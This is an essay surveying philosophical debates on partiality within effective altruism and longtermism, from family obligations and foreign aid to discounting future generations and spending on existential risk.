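People can try to do more good by setting aside more resources, or by getting better results from those they have already set aside. MacAskill counts only the second as part of effective altruism. His definition could have included a duty to sacrifice, for example that everyone must use at least a tenth of their time or money to do the most good. In the 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed such a clause and 12.5 per cent wanted one. MacAskill also hoped to attract people who doubt that they owe strangers very much. Giving What We Can, which runs the 10 per cent pledge, had tried describing giving as an obligation and as an opportunity, and found that "opportunity" worked much better.

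Suppose Ana, a nurse, takes home $60,000 a year. Her father has had a stroke, and she pays $12,000 a year for a carer. She then gives $6,000, a tenth of her income, to whichever charity she thinks will do the most good, wherever the recipients live. The $12,000 would do far more good if she gave that away too. But she never set it aside to do the most good, so on MacAskill's definition she practises effective altruism with the $6,000 and looks after her father with the $12,000. If his care became more expensive and she cut her gift to $2,000, she would still be practising effective altruism, but with less money.

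In their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* (2020), MacAskill and Theron Pummer apply this reply directly to the partiality objection. They grant that people have obligations to put friends and family ahead of strangers, and that these can often outweigh the reasons to promote the good. They argue that this shows only that people should not pursue the project of effective altruism all the time. They do not find the reply fully satisfactory, because a perfect effective altruist, who did pursue it all the time, might still neglect her father. So they add that effective altruists try to do the most good "without violating constraints". Ana's duty to her father would be one of these constraints.

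In a review of a book by MacAskill, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected that you should console a bereaved friend because it is your friend, and not "because you've already met your do-gooding quota". Jeff McMahan replies in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* that if having your own life to live cancelled your reason to save a stranger, it should also cancel your reason not to kill one, whenever killing mattered as much to you. This argument is too quick, since most people think the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to save. But Srinivasan's objection doesn't much weaken the limited project either, because Ana can pay for her father's care first simply because he is her father, without thinking about quotas.

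The reply has a more serious drawback. Amy Berg (2023) observes that effective altruism has long had a clear standard for where people ought to give but lacks one for how much. On MacAskill's definition, a millionaire who gives $50 a year to the best charity he can find is practising effective altruism to a very small degree, and the definition gives no grounds for criticising him. MacAskill thinks that how to do the most good is a more neglected question than how much to give, and arguably a more important one. That may be true, but much of the dispute about partiality concerns how much people ought to give.

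### Partiality inside the giving budget

The objection arises again when Ana decides what to do with her $6,000. If she gives to a food bank in her own town because the people there are her neighbours, she does nothing that MacAskill's definition forbids, but she isn't doing effective altruism, which requires counting foreigners' wellbeing equally.

MacAskill faced a similar choice. He had met patients at a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that leaves them incontinent and often makes them outcasts. In his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, he asks whether he should therefore have given to the Fistula Foundation, although he thought other charities would do more good with the money. He decided against it, since he would have been putting some people's needs ahead of others' merely because he happened to have met them, and on a different trip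 he would have met different people. He reasons the same way about donors who lose someone to a disease and want to fight that disease in particular. He writes that they should try to prevent deaths of any kind, and that any other decision would be "unfair on those we could have helped more".

Kate Grant, the foundation's chief executive, replied in *“Doing Good” Needed to Be Done a Bit Better* (2015) that MacAskill was wrong to call the hospital the main recipient of the foundation's money. The hospital had received only 15 per cent of the $27 million raised over the previous six years, and nothing in 2014. An organisation that Singer founded was recommending the foundation at the time, so a donor could have chosen it on impartial grounds. MacAskill's point about personal ties still holds, since it does not depend on which charity is better.

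This example is easy for MacAskill, though, because hardly anyone thinks that one visit to a hospital creates a special obligation to its patients. It is much harder to believe that Ana would be unfair to anybody by giving $500 to the stroke ward that saved her father. By 2019 MacAskill was more cautious. He mentions people who have already given away most of their resources and now want to support less effective charities that are "dear to one's heart", and says that any view about whether they must do the most good with that money too will be "highly controversial".

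The exclusion of national partiality also has a gap, because it covers only views about which outcomes are better. David Miller's claim about compatriots concerns duties, which the qualification about constraints allows for. A follower of Miller could say that sending money abroad before her compatriots have enough would violate a constraint. MacAskill and Pummer give duties to friends and family as examples but do not settle which other duties qualify. If duties to compatriots do, this donor could call herself an effective altruist without ever giving abroad.

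### Must people who give, give effectively?

Perhaps Ana need not give anything, but if she does give, she must give where the money does the most good. Joe Horton and Pummer (2017) defend this view, which they call conditional effective altruism, in *Effective altruism for everyone*. It relies on rescue cases like one of Derek Parfit's. A man can save one or both of a stranger's arms, and either rescue requires the same great sacrifice from him. The sacrifice is large enough that he need not help. But if he is going to make it anyway, it seems wrong to save only one arm.

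McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, argues that ordinary giving differs from the arm case. The man who saves one arm lets the stranger lose the other for no reason. If Ana gives to the stroke ward, she helps patients who would have missed that help had she given elsewhere, and turning away from a ward she cares about would also be a sacrifice for her.

The timing of the choice matters even more. Shelly Kagan imagined a rescuer who enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, can carry only one of them, and takes the bird. McMahan agrees that this is wrong, because the rescuer has already taken the risk and could now save the child without any further risk. He then changes the case so that the child and the bird are near different entrances, and the rescuer must choose between them before going in. Saving the child now requires taking the risk. If the rescuer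 could permissibly have stayed outside, it is hard to explain why going in for the bird is forbidden. Donors choose a charity before they give their money, so they are like the rescuer who is still outside.

McMahan counts himself an effective altruist and dislikes this result, since he finds it counterintuitive that anyone may save a bird when they could save a child at the same risk. But conditional effective altruism implies that if giving to the stroke ward is wrong and keeping the money is permissible, then someone who will never give to a malaria charity ought to keep her money. McMahan cannot believe that morality works like this. He suggests, without much confidence, that some acts might be wrong yet not impermissible.

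Horton also makes an exception that would help Ana. In his view, people who are willing to make a sacrifice need not do the most good with it if they have "adequate agent-relative reasons" to favour the lesser good. McMahan doubts that a passion for birds is an adequate reason, but a father's stroke might be. So even if the conditional view is correct, its defenders have to say which ties justify giving less effectively, and people who believe in special obligations will think that many do.

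In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?* (2018), Thomas Sinclair argues that Horton and Pummer wrongly treat doing the most good as the default, from which people may depart mainly because of the sacrifice it would require of them. He thinks morality is better understood in terms of duties and the claims people have on one another. A requirement to give effectively would then apply only where donors are meeting claims, and not to help that is purely optional. For people who think in these terms, Horton and Pummer propose that anyone who is badly off enough has a claim on those who can help enough, and that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for one set of claims when the same sacrifice would satisfy a weightier set. The disagreement is therefore about whether a child in Nigeria has a claim on Ana at all, and how it compares with the claims of people close to her.

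In *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, Brian Berkey (2020) argues that conditional obligations cover only a narrow range of charitable giving, so effective altruists must hold that well-off people have fairly demanding duties whether or not they have decided to give. McMahan recommends a similar strategy. This strategy would undo much of MacAskill's reply, because the carer's wages would then have to be weighed against a demanding duty to strangers. MacAskill can avoid this by keeping all claims about what people ought to do out of effective altruism. But then effective altruism gives him no grounds for telling donors who favour their own town that they are being unfair.

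Pummer's later book *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) takes a position between these two. According to Sinclair's *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024), Pummer thinks many people must spend at least 10 per cent of their time and money on helping others, and those who do only this minimum must do so as cost-effectively as possible. Some special connections can justify giving less, such as when a parent has medical bills, but membership of a club that someone chose to join cannot. On this view, Ana's $12,000 reduces what she owes to strangers, which is closer to what most people believe than a definition that doesn't address it.

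Sinclair doubts that donors are like the passer-by at Singer's pond. He thinks leaving the drowning child is so wrong because the passer-by has taken in the child's plight and walks on anyway. A cyclist who fails to notice a small child slipping through a school's broken gate towards a river does not commit that wrong, even if he has warned the authorities for years that the gate would lead to a death. Parents are expected to watch over their own children, so for them failing to notice can be a wrong in itself. If Sinclair is right, personal contact can matter morally, and MacAskill's meeting with the fistula patients might be more relevant than he thought. One worry is that people could escape their duties by looking away. Sinclair accepts that inattention can be negligent, but says nobody can assume that strangers are owed the attention that parents owe their children.

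### How large a weight would change the answer

Another reply allows partiality into the giving budget and asks how strong it would have to be to make a difference. A person's partiality weight, *w*, is the number of times more they count a benefit to someone close than the same benefit to a stranger. The mother who counted her child's wellbeing double had a weight of 2. If a sum of money would do *b* units of good for people close to the donor or *s* units for strangers, helping strangers wins when

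*s* > *w* × *b*, or equivalently *s* / *b* > *w*.

For example, if one charity can save a life in the donor's own country for $300,000 and another can save one abroad for $3,000, the ratio is 100. A donor with a weight of 20 should give abroad, and a donor with a weight of 150 should give at home.

The charity evaluator GiveWell uses the $3,000 estimate in *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* for a programme in Nigeria that gives children preventive malaria drugs during the months when the disease spreads most. A monthly course costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 courses, so $3,000 covers about 500 children for a season. GiveWell estimates that 70 per cent of malaria deaths occur in those months and that the drugs reduce deaths by 46 per cent. It also adjusts for how a donation affects what other funders do.

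Averages over many grants are higher. GiveWell (2025) reported directing $397 million to programmes in 2024 and expected this to save 74,000 lives, or one for every $5,400. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that its earlier funding of slightly more than $1 billion had saved over 100,000 lives, at a cost of roughly $10,000 each. Some of the money in both totals paid for benefits other than saving lives.

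MacAskill and Pummer compare GiveWell's estimate at the time, $3,500, with the $9.5 million at which the US government typically valued a life in 2017. Here is the same comparison with the newer costs:

| Cost of saving a life abroad | Weight needed to prefer saving one at home for $9.5 million |
|---|---|
| $3,000 (GiveWell, malaria drugs in Nigeria) | about 3,200 |
| $5,400 (GiveWell, 2024 average) | about 1,800 |
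| $10,000 (Coefficient Giving, past average) | about 950 |

Official US values have risen since 2017, which would make these weights even larger. But the comparison can mislead, because the two figures measure different things. GiveWell estimates what it costs to prevent a death. The US figure, called the value of a statistical life, reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $95 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9.5 million to prevent one expected death. Officials use the figure to decide how much safety is worth buying, and a road barrier that saves lives for $2 million each easily meets that standard. A donor who looks for inexpensive ways to save lives at home may therefore spend much less than $9.5 million per life. If she finds one that costs $300,000 per life, the weight she needs falls to between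 30 and 100.

### The order of love

In early 2025 the argument about partiality extended to government policy. The Trump administration had frozen foreign aid, and Vice President JD Vance defended its priorities on Fox News by appealing to a Christian idea, the *ordo amoris* or order of love. Vance said people should love their family first, then their neighbours, community and fellow citizens, "and then after that, prioritize the rest of the world".

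Pope Francis answered that February in a letter to the American bishops, writing that Christian love does not spread outwards in circles from one's own interests, and that people discover its true order by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a stranger. Catholics disagreed about Vance's reading. Terence Sweeney, writing in the Catholic magazine America, accepted that a man sins if he feeds other people's children and not his own, but argued that Augustine, who developed the idea, gave great importance to need. *From the Editor's Desk* (2025), in the journal Theological Studies, quoted the theologian Stephen Pope's view that no true Catholic ethic pushes large numbers of suffering people "to the outer periphery of our moral concern".

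The blogger Scott Alexander thought that the order of love had little to do with the actual decision about whether to cut foreign aid. In *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow To The Best Possible Alternative* (2025), he considered PEPFAR, the programme begun under George W. Bush that supplies AIDS drugs, mostly in Africa. It cost $6 billion a year and, on his estimate, saved about 250,000 lives a year, or one for every $24,000. If the government cancelled it, the money would go back into general spending, not to the best programme for Americans. He guessed that it would then do about a hundredth as much good, equivalent to saving 2,500 American lives. On these figures, only someone who valued an American more than 100 times as much as a foreigner should want to cancel PEPFAR. When Alexander once asked his readers how they valued animals compared with people, their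 answers put a hundredth of a person's value between the value of a cow and that of a chicken.

Alexander's figure of 100 is a rough guess based on Toby Ord's comparisons of charities, not on a study of federal programmes. He first guessed 1,000, then checked whether that was plausible. If the money went to a programme that saved 25,000 American lives, a weight of just over 10 would favour cancelling PEPFAR. Alexander replies that if anyone in government could reliably move money to the best domestic programme, they would have done it already. This is convincing about the federal budget, but less so about a family or a small charity, which can decide exactly where its savings go.

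Within days of the freeze, the State Department allowed PEPFAR's HIV treatment to resume, though most prevention work stayed suspended. In July 2025 Congress dropped a proposed $400 million cut to the programme from a package of foreign aid cuts. That September the State Department published a plan to replace much of the existing system with agreements under which recipient governments gradually take over the costs. Kenya signed the first of these in December.

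### Where weights stop working

Alexander assumes that putting Americans first means giving them extra weight. Vance's list could instead mean that each circle must have what it needs before the next gets anything. Foreign aid would then never be justified, however much less it cost to help people abroad, because some Americans will always need something. Few people accept so strict an order, and Sweeney's emphasis on need rules it out, but Alexander's calculation cannot refute it.

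Duties within families do not look like weights either. At GiveWell's estimate for Nigeria, the $12,000 that Ana spends on her father's carer could save four children. Suppose each child would gain 50 years of life, and the year of care benefits her father as much as an extra half-year of good life would. The children would gain 200 years in total, so Ana would have to give her father's benefit more than 400 times the weight of theirs to justify hiring the carer. Hardly anyone who thinks she should hire the carer believes that her father matters 400 times as much as a Nigerian child. They probably think that she has to look after him to some reasonable standard before she compares benefits. This view fits MacAskill and Pummer's talk of constraints better than it fits a formula for weighting benefits.

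The formula also implies much more than keeping PEPFAR. If foreign aid does several hundred times as much good per dollar as ordinary domestic spending, a government with a weight of 100 should keep moving money abroad until the best opportunities run out. Alexander does not want that, and he prefers fixed shares to ratios. He would spend about 1 per cent of the federal budget on foreign aid, as effectively as possible, and let Americans have the rest without comparing every dollar. He thinks PEPFAR is effective enough that the share would have to be set below 0.1 per cent before it was cut. Sweeney reports that Augustine similarly told his congregation that if they would not leave everything to the poor, they should at least divide it between the poor and their children.

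Fixed shares let a government or a family be partial with most of its money and impartial with the rest, much as Ana is with her salary. But somebody still has to set the share, and Alexander admits he has no principled way to do it. He thinks individuals should give between 1 and 10 per cent of their income, and would not blame someone who used that money to save a brother in danger.

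## Future generations and existential risk

Effective altruists also want to help people who will live thousands of years from now and will have no parent, friend or fellow citizen among people alive today. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists think improving it usually outweighs everything else.

MacAskill defends the weaker view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He grants two reasons to care more about people alive now. We have special relationships with some of them, and many others have benefited us through their work and taxes, whereas future people cannot benefit us in this way. But he writes that these reasons "do not change the upshot of my argument", because he claims only that future people matter significantly, not that they always matter as much as people alive now. He compares future people to the citizens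 of Atlantis. If explorers found such a civilisation on the seabed, we should care whether our waste was poisoning its people, even though we were not related to them.

In *Save the Children's Children*, a review of the book, the philosopher Julian Baggini replies that special relationships do change the conclusion. He thinks a parent who loves their own child no more than other children is a "moral monster", and that longtermists ask people to become more like gods than human beings by insisting on equal concern for everyone who will ever live. This is unfair to MacAskill, who explicitly allows unequal concern. Baggini could still be right about the conclusion, depending on how much less future people count and how many of them there will be. MacAskill calculates that if humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and its population stays the same, 80 trillion people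 are still to come, or 10,000 for every person alive today.

### Discounting for kinship

Economists compare present costs with future benefits by using a discount rate, the lowest return that makes a project worth its cost. The standard formula comes from Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The term *ηg* lowers the value of future benefits because their recipients will probably be richer, a reason unrelated to partiality. Pure time preference, *δ*, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later.

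In the debate about climate policy, William Nordhaus set *δ*, the rate of pure time preference, at 1.5 per cent a year. Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1 per cent, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. If *η*, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, a benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $32,000 today with Nordhaus's figure and $125,000 with Stern's.

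Most moral philosophers think pure time preference is unjustified, because people's needs are no less pressing if they are born later. Mogensen (2022), in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?*, points out that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking she has a higher moral status. People might likewise have agent-relative reasons to care more about the next generation than about later ones. The next generation includes our children, nephews and nieces, the one after that includes our grandchildren, and the ties weaken from there. Mogensen calls giving later generations less weight for this reason "discounting for kinship".

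One of Derek Parfit's two objections to this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) was that special relationships make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harms, so kinship cannot justify discounting those harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since someone who could turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one has a much stronger reason not to if the one is their own child. He adds that climate policy affects who is born. In a few centuries, everyone living with a policy's results may be people who would not have existed without it, and on some accounts the policy cannot harm them.

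Parfit also objected that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate. We owe some concern to complete strangers, and we can't owe our own descendants less than that, so *δ* must eventually fall towards zero. Mogensen agrees. Economists usually prefer a constant rate because a society with a falling one may make a plan and later abandon it without having learned anything new. Mogensen doesn't think this is irrational, since by then the society consists of different people with different children, and two people can disagree without either being inconsistent.

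Kinship does little to justify favouring people alive today over future generations when a single country sets its climate policy. A typical Norwegian is equally unrelated to Bangladeshis alive today and to those who will live in 2200, so kinship gives her no reason to favour either group. Mogensen therefore considers what reasons everyone now alive might have as a group. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two women can save exactly two of them, but only by cooperating. Neither woman has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, people now living may share a reason to favour the next generation, who will all be children of someone in the group. Mogensen leaves open what this shared reason would require of any individual.

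### Why descendants never count for less than strangers

Parfit's point about strangers limits how far this discounting can go. If a living stranger has a weight of 1, a descendant has a weight of 1 + *k*, where *k* is the extra weight given for the tie and shrinks with each generation. Even when *k* falls to zero, the descendant counts as much as the stranger. If people count those close to them *w* times as much as a stranger, their most distant descendants count at least 1/*w* times as much as those close to them.

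At a constant discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, wellbeing 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,710 as much as wellbeing today. To justify that, people would have to value a benefit to one of their own more than the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would require excessive "clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight given to future wellbeing should never fall below 1/500, which a constant 1.5 per cent rate reaches after about 417 years. This figure is his plausible judgement, and others might choose 1/100 or 1/1,000.

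Mogensen thinks the limit on partiality still applies when humanity decides as a whole, even though no living person is then a stranger. Humanity could have discovered people on another planet, who would be strangers, and he thinks the accident that it hasn't cannot make it right to care less about our descendants.

If each future person counts 1/500 as much as a living person, 4 trillion future people weigh as much as the 8 billion alive today. MacAskill's 80 trillion weigh 20 times as much, even at this lowest value. Living people would outweigh them only if the factor fell below 1/10,000, and hardly anyone would claim that their own people matter 10,000 times as much as strangers. MacAskill's conclusion therefore holds in this calculation.

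Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that closeness in time is itself a tie, because people who live at about the same time face many of the same events and share responsibility for them. He imagines a woman in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and one that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would stop the earlier one. But Lloyd also believes in a general duty to save anyone, so the weight he gives to future people levels off above zero too.

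Lloyd discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that suggests ordinary people make the same distinction. The median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 per cent. Yet 64 per cent said a death in a hundred years is as bad as a death next year. These answers are consistent if people rank the outcomes impartially and also have agent-relative reasons to favour the present. Some respondents may instead have doubted that the later lives would be saved.

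### When the stakes are very large

A believer in special obligations could object that such sums only compare outcomes, and that duties to one's family do not depend on those comparisons. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill answer this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They grant that morality includes constraints and lets people favour their own concerns to some extent, but argue that these matter less as the stakes rise. If one option is enormously better than the others, breaks no serious constraint and requires comparatively little sacrifice, the agent ought to choose it or something nearly as good. They think many of today's most important decisions meet these conditions.

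The argument applies more easily to the $6,000 that Ana gives to charity than to the $12,000 she spends on her father's carer, because leaving him without care might break a serious constraint. It also relies on tiny probabilities. If 80 trillion future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 20 trillion would save four lives on average, as many as her $12,000 could save from malaria. Discounting for kinship doesn't change this figure, since distant descendants count as much as living strangers. Nobody can measure such a small change, and it is reasonable to doubt that it should decide anything.

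Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), sets such doubts aside and agrees that personal ties cannot block strong longtermism. Kinship, gratitude and friendship are reasons to care more about some people than about strangers. But we owe strangers a good deal, and a chance to help a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything. A critic of strong longtermism therefore needs a reason to care less about far-future people than about living *strangers*, and Riedener offers two.

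The first is authenticity. Riedener assumes that a good life contains goods such as friendship and achievement, not only pleasure, and that life in a million years will contain goods we cannot imagine. Someone who works to promote those goods cannot appreciate them. He compares her to Leah, who teaches Zen although she finds meditation tedious and does not really understand the philosophy.

His other reason is that such work adds less meaning to a person's life. In his example, a sperm donor meets his biological daughter when she is fifty and learns that her life has gone very well. Her life adds less meaning to his than to her mother's, because her mother raised her and shaped the virtues and friendships that made it good. Our connection to people in a million years would be even weaker than the donor's connection to his daughter.

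Riedener treats these reasons as a limit on what morality can demand, not as another discount factor, since a large enough future would outweigh any such factor. He argues that basing every choice on the far future would make people's lives so alienated that morality could not demand it, however many people were at stake. He still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

Riedener accepts that the argument about authenticity fails if pleasure is all that makes a life good, because we can appreciate the value of future people's pleasure. The argument is doubtful even if he is right about what makes a life good. A father who saves for his newborn daughter doesn't know what she will come to love, and it may baffle him, but his concern for her is authentic. Riedener could reply that the father at least knows the range of possibilities. Still, reducing existential risk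 largely means preventing things like wars and pandemics, and we understand well why those are bad.

### What a catastrophe would do to people alive now

Partiality can also be a reason to reduce existential risk. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the next ten years would kill people's own children, parents and neighbours. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley calculate how much the US government should spend to prevent such a catastrophe if it considers only its own citizens.

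Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord made in 2020 for the following hundred years. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. By their calculation, these figures imply at least a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, which is at least five out of every nine. If the risk is constant, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. An American alive today therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

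Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, so these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even without counting the benefits to foreigners and future generations.

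The estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation, because it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans would not cover the cost. But Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

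Partial and impartial governments would still spend the money differently. Refuges in which a small group could survive and later rebuild civilisation would save few people alive today, but could save everyone who might come after. An impartial government would give nuclear war lower priority than a partial one would, because Ord put the chance that it permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend on refuges only what citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, that would raise $1.65 billion.

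They also advise longtermists not to push governments any further. A government that accepted strong longtermism might cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would not accept this.

### Why timing matters

Partiality gives us strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe only if it could come soon. A disaster in 2030 would kill our families, whereas one in 2530 would kill distant descendants, who have little more claim on us than strangers do.

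Concern for living people can favour taking risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people who already exist should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In his simplest model, these people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence would either kill them all immediately or provide medicine that raises the average to 1,400 years. Building it at once increases their life expectancy if the risk of death is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

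Waiting for safety research can be better still, but only for a few years in most of Bostrom's cases, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If 80 trillion future people count equally, a reduction of less than one in a million is enough.

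Bostrom's paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent". He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future people. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Adding up years of life may also miss what parents want. A mother might accept a 20 per cent risk of death for herself in exchange for a very long life and still refuse to impose that risk on her child.

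### A war that kills 99 per cent

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last for millions of years.

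A woman with ten close relatives would expect to lose 9.9 of them in the first war and another 0.1 in the second. The table shows the same comparison for the whole world, with losses measured in lives of people alive today, on the assumption that the survivors of the first war would eventually have 80 trillion descendants.

| How much future people count | Loss if 99 per cent die | Further loss if everyone dies |
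|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.92 billion | 0.08 billion |
| 1.5 per cent less for each year | 7.92 billion | at most 6.8 billion |
| 1/500 each | 7.92 billion | about 160 billion |
| Equally | 7.92 billion | about 80,000 billion |

The second row assumes 100 million births a year, but the real figure would be much lower at first because 80 million survivors would have far fewer children. So a constant discount rate supports the common view, but discounting for kinship supports Parfit, even though it was meant to justify favouring the present.

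MacAskill notes that if 99 per cent of humanity died, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have modern knowledge. Baggini concludes that humanity might be fine in the long run, and adds, "It's the coming century I'm worried about." Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would share that worry.

Many people's views on how bad extinction would be are not fixed. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when the researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

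Attachment can also make extinction uniquely bad. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone alive today will live to a normal age but that nobody can have more children. He thinks most people would still be deeply distressed and would lose interest in much of what they do, from cancer research to writing novels, because they rely on later people to carry these things on.

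Scheffler argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) that our reasons to care about posterity come largely from what we already love and value. He also sees a kind of reciprocity, in that future people depend on us for their existence, and much of what we do would lose its point without them. If he is right, MacAskill conceded too much when he accepted that future people do not benefit us.

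These reasons make the death of the last 80 million people far worse than the loss of 80 million lives would otherwise be, but they don't grow in proportion to the number of future people. A woman who wants humanity and its traditions to continue has a strong reason to prevent extinction, yet she might care very little whether 80 trillion or 8 trillion people come after her. Her reasons may also be weaker for descendants so distant that they share nothing she values.
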